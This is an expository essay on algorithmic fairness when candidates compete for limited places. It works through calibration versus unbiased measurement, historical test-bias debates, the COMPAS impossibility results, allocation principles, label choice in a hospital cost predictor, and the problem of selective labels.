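# Fair predictions and unfair selections: how an unbiased predictor can still lead to unfair choices among candidates

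## What separates a fair prediction from a fair selection

Employers, universities, hospitals and public agencies often have more candidates than places. Many of them use a statistical model to predict something about each candidate, such as how well an applicant would do a job or whether a borrower would repay, and then choose the people with the best predictions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when such procedures treat members of particular groups unfairly, and much of their work has looked for faults in the model. But the choice depends on who ranks highest, so it can disadvantage a group even when the model has no faults.

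In a simple example, eight people apply for two places, which go to the candidates with the highest scores. The four in group A have scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1, and the four in group B have scores of 6, 5.5, 4.5 and 4. Both groups average 5, but group A gets both places because it has the two highest scores as well as the two lowest, while group B's scores are all in between. Better data would not change this, because the ranking would be the same even if every score were exactly right.

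A predictor is a model that estimates something unknown about a person, and a score is the number it gives that person. The eight applicants are the pool. Capacity is the number or share of the pool that can get a place, here two people or 25%. The cutoff is the lowest score that gets a place, here 8. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who get a place, here 50% for group A and 0% for group B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 0 for group B. A common benchmark for this ratio is 0.8, from the "80 percent rule" that comes up in discussions of disparate impact, the part of discrimination law that deals with practices that disadvantage one group more than others, whatever their intent.

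These figures belong to the pool and the capacity together. If the organisation finds money for more places, they move:

| Places | Cutoff | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 0% | 0 (group B) |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 (group B) |
| 4 | 5.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.67 (group A) |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 (group A) |

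The scores are the same in the top and bottom rows. With six places, group A is the one with grounds to complain.

### Three criteria, and what each one describes

G is a candidate's group and S is the candidate's score. D = 1 if the candidate gets a place, and Y = 1 if the candidate is actually qualified, or will actually repay the loan or finish the degree.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups:

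P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The definition of a fair selection refers only to decisions, not to scores or anyone's real quality, so an organisation can check whether it has been met by counting on the day of the selection.

Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among those who are in fact qualified:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

This criterion also describes decisions, but it compares them with each person's true quality, which is harder to learn. The result also depends on the threshold for "qualified". If a true quality of 5 is enough, each group in the example has two qualified members. Both from group A are selected and neither from group B is, which plainly violates the criterion. If the job requires a 7, group B has no qualified members, so the groups can't be compared.

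Calibration is a property of scores. Among all the people who receive a given score, the average true outcome should equal that score. When the score is a probability, and the requirement applies within each group, the formula is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

No decision appears here. A calibrated score can sit in a database for years without anyone gaining or losing a place by it.

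The three criteria conflict in most realistic cases, and people often mistake one for another because researchers use the same names for scores and for decisions. The confusion is sometimes harmless. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that if a score is statistically independent of group membership, any cutoff applied to both groups selects them at equal rates. But independence requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, and the eight candidates meet only the far weaker condition of equal averages.

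As Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, even perfect calibration generally does not carry over when a cutoff turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. The corresponding property for decisions is predictive parity, which means that selected candidates succeed equally often whichever group they come from, and the same holds for rejected candidates. Suppose the eight candidates' scores are their true chances of success out of ten, and each group gets two of the four places. Group A's two selected candidates have chances of 90% and 80%, an average of 85%, while group B's have 60% and 55%, an average of 57.5%. The scores are calibrated and the selection rates are equal, but group B's selected candidates fail nearly three times as often.

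Limited capacity adds a further difficulty, because most of these criteria were developed for models that judge each person separately. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) shows that when the number of acceptances is limited, a model can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity and still produce an unfair selection. It defines fairness as "equal selection", which requires that each position be equally likely to go to a qualified member of either group. A difference in group size is enough to violate this standard. If a model accepts 10% of each group, and one group sends four times as many applicants, that group will fill a single place about four times as often. People disagree about whether a small group should fill as many places as a large one, and many would say it should not. The result still matters to someone with a fixed number of places, because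 accepting applicants from each group at the same rate does not ensure that the groups get equal shares of the places.

Criteria that refer to true outcomes also have a weakness, because the organisation has only predicted outcomes when it decides. Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, measured how much disparity can go undetected as a result. The study distributes a limited budget so that two groups receive equal predicted benefit per head, then checks the distribution against true incomes in US Census data. The constraint removed about two thirds of the disparity that an unconstrained distribution would have caused. The remainder, 34.4% in California and 35.7% in Texas, was not visible in the predictions. Osei's budget is divisible, so one person can receive part of a grant, and the parity concerns the value a group receives rather than its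 selection rate. The one-third figure may therefore not hold for selections in which people are either in or out, but the warning against using predicted outcomes to certify a criterion about true ones should still apply.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

A vendor who calls a predictor unbiased may mean either of two things. Let Q be a candidate's true quality.

A measurement is unbiased if E[S | Q = q] = q, meaning that the scores of all people whose true quality is q average q. Some scores are too high and others too low, but the errors average to zero.

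Calibrated prediction means E[Q | S = s] = s. Gather all the people whose score is s, and their true quality averages s.

Whenever scores contain error, a score that satisfies one formula will normally fail the other. The formulas look like mirror images and are easy to mistake for the same requirement. On his blog, the statistician Gelman (2018) calls unbiased estimation and unbiased prediction "similar-sounding but different concepts" and admits he has been sloppy about the distinction himself.

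Czyz works through Gelman's example of predicting a woman's height from her mother's. Both generations average 160 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the correlation between mother and daughter is 0.5. Daughters of 180 cm mothers average 170 cm, so 170 cm is the calibrated prediction for them. But daughters who are themselves 180 cm tall have mothers who average 170 cm, so the predictions for these daughters average only 165 cm. Because these predictions are 15 cm too low on average, the calibrated prediction is biased by the standard of unbiased measurement.

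That bias can be removed, but doing so creates a worse problem. To be right on average for daughters of every true height, a predictor has to double the mother's distance from the mean. For a mother of 180 cm, it predicts 200 cm, which is 30 cm more than the average height of her daughters.

Someone choosing candidates is in the position of the person who knows only the mother's height. The score is in view and the quality is not, so calibration is the property that tells the chooser what to expect. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the disappointment that follows from treating an unbiased measurement as if it were calibrated. Let V be the variance of the errors, and let λ, the reliability, be the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If an organisation picks the top scorer among N candidates, that person's score exceeds their true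 quality on average by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight candidates m is about 1.42. If errors vary as much as true quality does, each with a standard deviation of 1, then λ is 0.5 and the excess is about 1.0. The winner scores about 2.0 above the mean and is really about 1.0 above it. The measurement errors still average zero across the pool. They do not average zero among the people at the top, because a lucky error is part of how people get there.

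One can calibrate such a score by shrinking it toward the mean, multiplying each candidate's distance from the mean by λ. If λ and the mean are the same for everyone, shrinking changes the winner's predicted quality but not the ranking, so the same people are selected. Shrinking can change who is selected when one group's scores contain more error than the other's. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models this situation, using scores that are unbiased for everyone in the measurement sense.

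Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A predictor that gave all eight candidates a 5 would be calibrated within both groups, since both do average 5, but the organisation would have to draw lots to choose among them. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is logically independent of sharpness, which is how close scores are to a definite yes or no. A buyer told that a tool is "unbiased" therefore still has to ask which formula it satisfies and how far it distinguishes among the people it scores.

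### Who is responsible for what

The people who build a predictor are often not the people who use it to select candidates. In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) distinguish the two roles. The prediction-modeller, typically a data scientist or an outside software firm, estimates an unknown quantity. The decision-maker, such as a bank manager or a doctor, uses the estimate to make a decision about someone. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that only the whole system, predictor and decision rule together, can properly be called fair or unfair, because predictions on their own do not affect anyone's life and different decision-makers can use the same predictions differently.

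Their example is a bank that wants to maximise its profit. Let p be an applicant's probability of repaying, α the profit on a repaid loan, β the loss on a default, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. The bank should lend when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose a repaid loan earns 20, a default costs 80, and the money has no other use. The bank then lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. If it raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan earns 40, and repayment chances stay the same, the cutoff drops to about 0.67. Everyone between the two cutoffs now gets a loan, and if one group is more common in that range, the balance between the groups shifts. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that a rule that is fair at one cutoff may not be fair at another. The bank's cutoff depends on costs. When places are limited, the cutoff depends on capacity instead,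 and the modeller has no more control over it.

Each role owes the other certain information. The decision-maker has to tell the modeller what to predict and, if fairness between groups is a concern, which groups. The modeller has to supply:

- a predictor that gives probabilities, since a bare yes or no already has somebody's cutoff built into it;
- a report of how well it performs;
- a way to convert its scores into calibrated probabilities, separately for each group if fairness is a concern;
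- for each group, the distribution of its members over the range of probabilities.

The comparison of averages in the eight-candidate pool leaves out the last item. A decision-maker who has the full distributions can work out the selection rates at any capacity before choosing anybody, but two averages of 5 are not enough to do this.

A modeller can take on some of the responsibility for fair selection by building a fairness requirement into the predictor's training, but only if the decision-maker fixes the decision rule beforehand and keeps to it. The modeller can then worry less about errors far from the cutoff, because they don't change any decisions. If the rule might change, the probabilities need to be good over the whole range.

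Scantamburlo and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they do not test it inside an organisation. Other writers argue that a prediction can itself be unfair. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, agrees that accuracy applies to predictions and utility to decisions, but concludes that there are two separate fairness problems: systematic errors about a group, and an unjust distribution of goods. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), likewise hold that predictive models should meet their own standard of justice, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it. On their view, a firm could not excuse a predictor that works badly for one group by saying that its clients make the decisions. That seems right as a matter of professional duty, whether or not we call the fault unfairness. The dispute makes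 no difference for the eight candidates, because their scores are exact and any injustice must therefore lie in the allocation.

An impact ratio of 0 is a good reason to ask how the result came about, but it does not prove unfairness, just as equal selection rates do not prove fairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group gets a bad record through no fault of its own. If the two places are jobs that call for the strongest candidates available, and the scores measure what the jobs need, the employer has a good case for taking the 9 and the 8. If they are seats on a course meant to open a trade to both groups, a selection that leaves out all of group B fails at that purpose, even if the scores are accurate. Somebody has to decide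 what the places are for, because that can't be worked out from the scores.

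## Deciding what would make the selection fair

Psychologists were arguing about what makes a selection fair long before computer scientists did. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American colleges and employers relied heavily on standardised tests. Some groups scored lower than others, and researchers disagreed about whether that made the tests unfair. Much of today's argument about predictive models repeats theirs, sometimes with the same formulas.

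### Cleary's rule and Thorndike's reply

In 1968 T. Anne Cleary, who was studying the grades of Black and white college students, proposed judging a test by its errors of prediction. Her method fits a line that predicts people's later performance from their test scores. If the same line fits both groups, its predictions are not consistently too high or too low for either group, and the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. Today this would be called calibrated prediction within each group.

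Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet this standard and still reject many people who would have done well. Suppose group A's scores average 0 and group B's average −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and later performance is 0.5, and expected performance is half the score in both groups. An employer hires everyone who scores above group A's mean score, and a hire counts as a success if they perform above group A's mean performance.

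| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 50% | 15.9% |
| Share able to succeed | 50% | 30.9% |
| Share hired, among those able to succeed | 67% | 32% |
| Share who succeed, among those hired | 67% | 61% |

Group A's selection rate equals its success rate, while group B's selection rate is about half its success rate. This shortfall arises because the test is a weak predictor of performance. The groups differ by one standard deviation in scores but only half a standard deviation in performance, and the employer has to hire by score. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the two gaps would be the same size and group B's shortfall would disappear.

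Thorndike's remedy was to set the cutoffs so that the groups' selection rates have the same ratio as their success rates. If group A's cutoff stayed the same, group B's would fall to −0.5, and 30.9% of its candidates would get jobs.

Defenders of Cleary's rule answer that this treats equally promising people differently. A candidate from either group has a 50% chance of success with a score of 0 and a 39% chance with a score of −0.5. The employer would be hiring people from group B with a 39% chance while turning away people from group A with a chance of nearly 50%. Cole points out in *Bias in Selection*, a report for an American college-testing organisation, that when each person selected requires a lot of money or time, the institution naturally wants those most likely to succeed. Candidates who take a place and fail may also be harmed.

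Cole still favoured equal opportunity, which computer scientists later adopted with the same formula and name. In the example, capable candidates have a 67% chance of a job if they come from group A and 32% if they come from group B. To close that gap without changing group A's cutoff, the employer would have to hire about 43% of group B, although only 31% could succeed, and group B's marginal candidates would have only a 32% chance of success. That is a serious drawback for the employer, but Cole thought the institution should bear the burden of a poor predictor because it is the one that can look for a better predictor.

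The price is lower when places are limited and both cutoffs have to move. Cole worked through a case with the same two distributions, 400 applicants from the majority, 100 from the minority and 100 places:

| Rule | Selection rate, minority | Selection rate, majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Cole compared five such situations. Switching from hiring by probability of success to equal opportunity lowered the success rate of the people selected by at most seven percentage points, from 88% to 81%. These figures are calculated from assumed normal distributions, and a real employer could do better or worse.

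Thorndike's rule also has a flaw. Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and Measurement of Selection Bias*, point out that if selections must be proportional to successes, rejections should presumably be proportional to failures, and following one rule usually breaks the other. Suppose the employer has only half as many jobs and hires 25% of group A and 15.4% of group B. These rates satisfy Thorndike's rule, but group B now has 1.13 times group A's rejection rate and 1.38 times its failure rate. By the rule for rejections, the employer rejects too few people from group B relative to group A.

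Cleary's rule has a different weakness. In the example, people from group A who performed at their group's mean had an average test score of 0, while people from group B who performed equally well averaged −0.75. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, consider such results unreasonable because a test can count as unbiased even though equally able people from different groups have different expected scores. They draw on Roger Millsap's proof that, when groups differ in the ability being tested, a test can almost never both predict and measure in the same way for both groups. This is the same conflict as that between calibrated prediction and unbiased measurement. Borsboom and colleagues would give up equal prediction, partly because it depends on which later outcome the researcher picks and when. An employer who has only the scores may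 reasonably prefer to keep it.

### Why no selection can satisfy every criterion

The same conflict came back in 2016 with predictive models. In a small example of this conflict, forty people apply, twenty from each group, and a calibrated predictor gives each of them either an 80% or a 20% chance of success. The organisation takes everyone with a score of 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
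| Candidates scoring 80% (of whom succeed) | 15 (12) | 5 (4) |
| Candidates scoring 20% (of whom would succeed) | 5 (1) | 15 (3) |
| Base rate: share who are in fact qualified | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Qualified candidates who get a place | 12 of 13 (92%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Unqualified candidates who get a place | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |

Scores of 80% and 20% each mean the same thing in both groups. But among qualified candidates, those in group B are much more likely to be rejected, and among unqualified candidates, those in group A are much more likely to be selected.

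No adjustment of the numbers gets round this while the base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, T the share of its qualified candidates who get places, F the share of its unqualified candidates who do, and V the share of its selected candidates who succeed. Selected candidates who fail make up (1 − p)F of the group, and selected candidates who succeed make up pT, so

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × T

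If V and T are the same in both groups but p differs, F has to differ too. The only exceptions are trivial ones, where the predictor never selects anyone who fails or the rule selects nobody qualified. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a result like this for yes-or-no classifications, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one for scores.

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, prompted these proofs. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among offenders who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly classed 44.9% of the Black ones and 23.5% of the white ones as dangerous. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, accepted these figures but replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

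Some philosophers side with Northpointe and hold that calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, tests that view on a hiring committee. Of 500 male and 500 female applicants, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. The committee ignores gender and judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are. Its approvals are therefore much less reliable for women, but few people would accuse it of bias against men. Even if it gave every man five extra points, its approvals could still be less reliable for women, and anyone who insists on calibration would then have to say that the men still had a complaint.

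The choice is starker when jobs are limited. Suppose the employer has 100 jobs. If it draws lots among the 260 people the committee approved, every qualified applicant has the same 35% chance of a job, and about 69 of those hired are qualified. If it instead uses what it knows about the two groups to hire the people most likely to be qualified, all 100 jobs go to men. About 84 of those hired are then qualified, but none of the 18 qualified women whom the committee approved is hired. This selection follows calibrated predictions exactly, whether or not the law would allow it.

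Robert Long, a philosopher who defends calibration, argues that unequal error rates give nobody a complaint. A Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labels dangerous would have got the same score if he had been white and otherwise the same, so he has no reason to wish he belonged to the other group. Lippert-Rasmussen finds the argument forceful, but shows that it works just as well against calibration, because an unqualified man would have had the same 10% chance of approval if he had been a woman. If both versions hold, neither unequal error rates nor unequal calibration is enough by itself to prove a selection unfair when base rates differ.

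### Candidates far from the cutoff

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have another objection to error rates, which they call the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over all the qualified candidates or all the unqualified ones, including people whose scores are far from the cutoff. It can therefore change even when marginal candidates are treated the same as before.

In the forty-person example, 43% of group A's unqualified candidates get places. Suppose twenty more people from group A apply, all unqualified, and the predictor correctly gives each a zero. The organisation rejects them, and the rate drops to 3 in 27, or 11%. That is close to group B's 8%, though every original applicant gets the same answer as before. An organisation could therefore improve its figures by advertising more widely to people with no chance of a place.

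Borsboom and colleagues prove a related result for tests. They assume a test that measures equally well in both groups, a single cutoff, and abilities with different averages but the same spread. Candidates of equal ability then have the same chance of passing, whichever group they belong to. But a larger share of the suitable candidates pass in the group with the higher average, and a larger share of the unsuitable candidates fail in the group with the lower one. These shares differ between the groups because each share pools candidates of different abilities. Suitable members of the higher-scoring group tend to be further above the mark, where the test makes fewer mistakes. Several colleagues the team asked had assumed that equal treatment at each level of ability would guarantee equal accuracy overall.

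So a gap in error rates is weak evidence that anyone applied a double standard. A better test is whether marginal candidates from each group turn out equally well. But the objection is a weaker reply to Cole's complaint. In Thorndike's example, 68% of group B's capable candidates don't get jobs, and explaining the cause correctly doesn't make that matter less to them. The objection also assumes the scores are sound, so it gives no protection against a predictor built to predict a biased outcome.

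### Fair errors, then a just rule

One way to resolve the dispute is to use separate criteria for predictions and for the decisions based on them. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses "fairness" for the prediction and "justice" for the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A prediction is fair in this sense if its errors do not depend systematically on any characteristic of the candidate, including those that discrimination law does not protect. For example, if a public agency is the only source of a benefit and its predictor is consistently wrong about left-handed people, they cannot seek the benefit elsewhere.

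To check a predictor, they suggest running it on people who were not in the training data, recording each error, and measuring the share of the variation in the errors that the candidates' known characteristics explain. A high share is a bad sign, but a low one is only mildly reassuring, because the errors may depend on something that nobody recorded.

Taken literally, the requirement cannot be met for yes-or-no outcomes. A correct prediction of a 50% chance of success is off by one half whatever happens, while a correct prediction of 1% is usually off by only one hundredth, so the size of the errors must depend on the person. Kuppler and colleagues accept that perfect compliance may be impossible and call it an aspiration. A modeller can instead aim for errors that average zero for every kind of candidate, which is a demanding form of calibration. The forty-person predictor meets this standard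 for both groups and still has unequal error rates, so the proposal does not remove the conflict. It prioritises accuracy in the prediction and leaves every other concern, including compensation for past discrimination, to the decision rule.

They offer four principles for that rule, each with its own way of ranking people. Equality means either a lottery or the allocation that leaves everyone's outcomes as equal as possible. Desert puts the most deserving first, need puts the worst-off first, and efficiency puts those who would gain most first.

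The eight applicants from the opening example show how much these principles differ. Suppose the two places are on a training course and the scores exactly measure current skill. Group A's members score 9, 8, 2 and 1, and the course would raise their skill by 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 0.5. Group B's members score 6, 5.5, 4.5 and 4, and would gain 3, 3, 2 and 2. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality of skill after the course, where 0 means everyone is equally skilled.

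| Principle | Who gets the places | Places for A and B | Total gain | Gini afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert (current skill) | 9 and 8 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.302 |
| Need (lowest skill) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 2.5 | 0.234 |
| Efficiency | 6 and 5.5 | 0 and 2 | 6 | 0.293 |
| Equal outcomes | 2 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.230 |
| Lottery | any two | 1 and 1 on average | 3.4 on average | varies |

The predictions are perfect in every row, yet group B can get all of the places or none of them, depending on the principle used. Desert and need are opposite principles, but both give group A two places, because group A has both the strongest and the weakest applicants. An auditor who looked only at selection rates could not tell which of the two had been used.

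Kuppler and colleagues want the organisation to choose a principle that it can defend to everyone affected, and to involve those people in the choice. They do not say which principle is correct. Principles can also be combined, for instance by weighting them or by using one to break ties in another. The organisation should then find a criterion that represents its choice in the case at hand, predict that criterion if nobody can observe it yet, and check each of these steps for bias. The requirement to defend the choice to everyone is the weak point, because staff, applicants and funders may each have a good case for a different row of the table. Kuppler and colleagues expect bargaining power to affect who prevails.

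### Seeing the trade-offs before choosing

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, try to make that bargaining better informed. They would show people what each possible rule achieves before anyone commits to a definition of fairness. They borrow their method from welfare economics, which judges a policy by how well off it leaves people. The decision-maker has a utility, such as a bank's expected profit. Each group of candidates has one too, which is the average benefit its members receive. A notional social planner then scores the rule by comparing the groups. With U_a and U_b as the two groups' average benefits, an egalitarian planner wants to minimise

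|U_a − U_b|

while a planner who follows the philosopher John Rawls wants to maximise

min(U_a, U_b)

which is the benefit of the worse-off group.

The choice between these planners can matter a great deal to the decision-maker. Using data on German loan applicants, Gupta and colleagues found that a bank with separate cutoffs for each group could do as well as possible by the Rawlsian standard and keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but would keep less than 75% if it removed all inequality between the groups. They also found that the rules that best balanced accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor compromises when judged by profits and benefits instead.

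The training course shows the same pattern. Let the organiser's utility be the total gain in skill, which is at most 6. The Rawlsian planner would pick the applicants with skills of 2 and 6. Group A then gains 0.5 per head and group B 0.75, for a total of 5. The egalitarian planner would pick the applicant with a skill of 2 and the one with a skill of either 4 or 4.5, so that both groups gain 0.5 per head and the total is 4. Compared with the Rawlsian choice, the egalitarian one lowers the total by 1 and group B's gain by 0.25 per head, without helping group A.

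Gupta and colleagues also find that randomness can help. Instead of using a sharp cutoff, they let the probability of acceptance rise gradually with the score, which can reach compromises that no fixed rule offers. On the course, the organiser could pick the 2 and the 6 with a probability of five in seven, and the 2 and the 9 otherwise. Each group's expected gain is then about 0.54 and the expected total about 4.3, and everyone concerned does better than under the egalitarian planner's fixed choice. But the groups' gains are equal only in expectation, because either result of the draw gives one group more than the other.

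Their experiments give this idea partial support. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much room for compromise a set of rules leaves under the egalitarian standard, with one rule for both groups. On new cases, randomising raised the figure from 0.01 to 0.30 for one set of loan data, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 for the German data, and not at all for a set of hospital patients with sepsis. Under the Rawlsian standard, randomising made almost no difference. The approach also requires someone to put numbers on what a loan or a rejection is worth to the people who receive it. Gupta and colleagues say that people may dispute these numbers, and recommend testing how much the results depend on them.

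### Whether fairness is the right question

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading textbook on algorithmic fairness, now thinks that much of this work addresses the wrong problem. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks the reader to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Even with equal error rates, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

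Hiring software is his other main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the same candidate a much higher score. A tool that scored people at random would pass many tests of equality between groups, but it would still waste applicants' time and demean them. Because employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work, this burden would fall mostly on people with low incomes, and no criterion applied to one selection at a time can measure that.

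Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that somebody chooses the goal, the people subject to the decision and the available options before anyone calculates a fairness measure. A bank can approve and refuse loans fairly among its applicants even if a longer loan at lower interest would have served many of them better. The measure also leaves out people whom the bank discouraged from applying.

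These are strong reasons not to accept a bias audit as proof that a selection is just, but weaker reasons to stop asking about fairness. Narayanan accepts that fairness can be a property of the whole decision-making system, and he regards statistical measures as useful diagnostics, though never as constraints to satisfy. He also credits the fairness movement with some corrections, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. And an organisation with two places and eight applicants must still turn six people away, who are entitled to ask why even if its selection rule avoids the word "fair".

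The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, but discover them by choosing between particular policies. If he is right, a board asked to choose between desert and need before seeing any results won't have an answer. It is more realistic to ask the board to choose from a table showing who would get the places under each option and what would be lost. The approach of Gupta and colleagues seems most useful for this.

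The table should include options that change the number of places. Narayanan notes that discussions of scarce resources usually treat the budget as fixed, although data collection and modelling cost money too. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on better predictions. A third place on the training course would let the organiser take the applicant at 2 as well as those at 6 and 5.5. The total gain would be 8, two points more than the most that two places allow, and both groups would have someone on the course.

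## Choosing the outcome to predict

Once an organisation has decided what its places are for, it needs a recorded outcome for a model to predict. Data scientists call this outcome the label, and it is usually a stand-in for the one the organisation cares about. An employer wants people who will do good work but has only supervisors' ratings, and a health system wants to find its sickest patients but has only their bills. A predictor can be calibrated for the label in every group and still consistently underrate one group on the outcome that matters.

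Suppose a clinic spends $1,000 a year per illness on patients in group A but only $800 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A perfect predictor of spending gives the same $4,000 score to a group A patient with four illnesses and a group B patient with five. If the clinic offers extra care to patients with high scores, group B patients have to be sicker to get it. A more accurate predictor would not help, because this one already predicts spending perfectly.

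### A health programme that used cost to measure need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a very similar case in American health care. A large hospital had a programme that gave patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The hospital used a commercial predictor to score patients. It automatically put those above the 97th percentile forward for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

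Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial predictor, but this team had its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The scores were about right as predictions of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But the scores were poor predictions of health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

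The difference arose because the predictor's maker had trained it to predict total medical spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, jobs, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Leaving race out of the predictor's inputs did not prevent the problem.

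Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients cleared it, compared with 2.8% of white patients. The programme favoured Black patients by that measure, but it selected too few of them given how ill they were.

To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. The Black share of those above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows that the bias was large, but not what a better label would achieve, because the simulation relied on illnesses that nobody could have known about in advance and brought in no sick white patients from below the cutoff.

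The team's second experiment is a better guide. They trained three new predictors in the same way on different labels, and looked at the patients each one placed above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
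| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the predictors' performance much less. Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from each score band would have given 26.9%.

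The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new label cut this excess by 84%. That figure comes from a test, not from actual enrolments, and the paper ends with a plan to use the new label in a later version. The patient records are now more than ten years old. Since then the European Union has adopted its AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, as Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) note in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The hospital's predictor was accurate about cost, so an accuracy requirement protects patients only if someone specifies the right outcome.

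### Outcomes known only for people already selected

The hospital had cost data for every patient, but many organisations see outcomes only for the people they select. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer finds out whether people perform well only if it hires them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. A predictor trained on them has the most data on the kinds of people earlier staff favoured and none on the kinds they always turned away.

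The same gap in the records undermines fairness checks. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results in the whole pool. The extreme case is equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to be selected at the same rate in every group. Among accepted people that rate is always 100%, so the check passes however unfair the selection was.

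Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can create new errors. Suppose a model overrates rejected applicants by ten percentage points in both groups, and the bank rejects 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The bank then overstates group A's base rate by five points and group B's by eight, so its estimate of the difference between the groups is off by three points.

Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that a lender that starts out cautious can stay that way. They used real credit-score data to simulate a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank lends to everyone above a starting credit-score cutoff, trains a predictor on the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, the later decisions satisfied demographic parity but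 were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected.

A lower starting cutoff helps, but with any fixed cutoff, the bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Its records therefore show mistaken loans but not mistaken refusals. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a series of fixed cutoffs will never reach the best rule if the first cutoff is too strict and the training method changes its rule only when the data contain a mistake.

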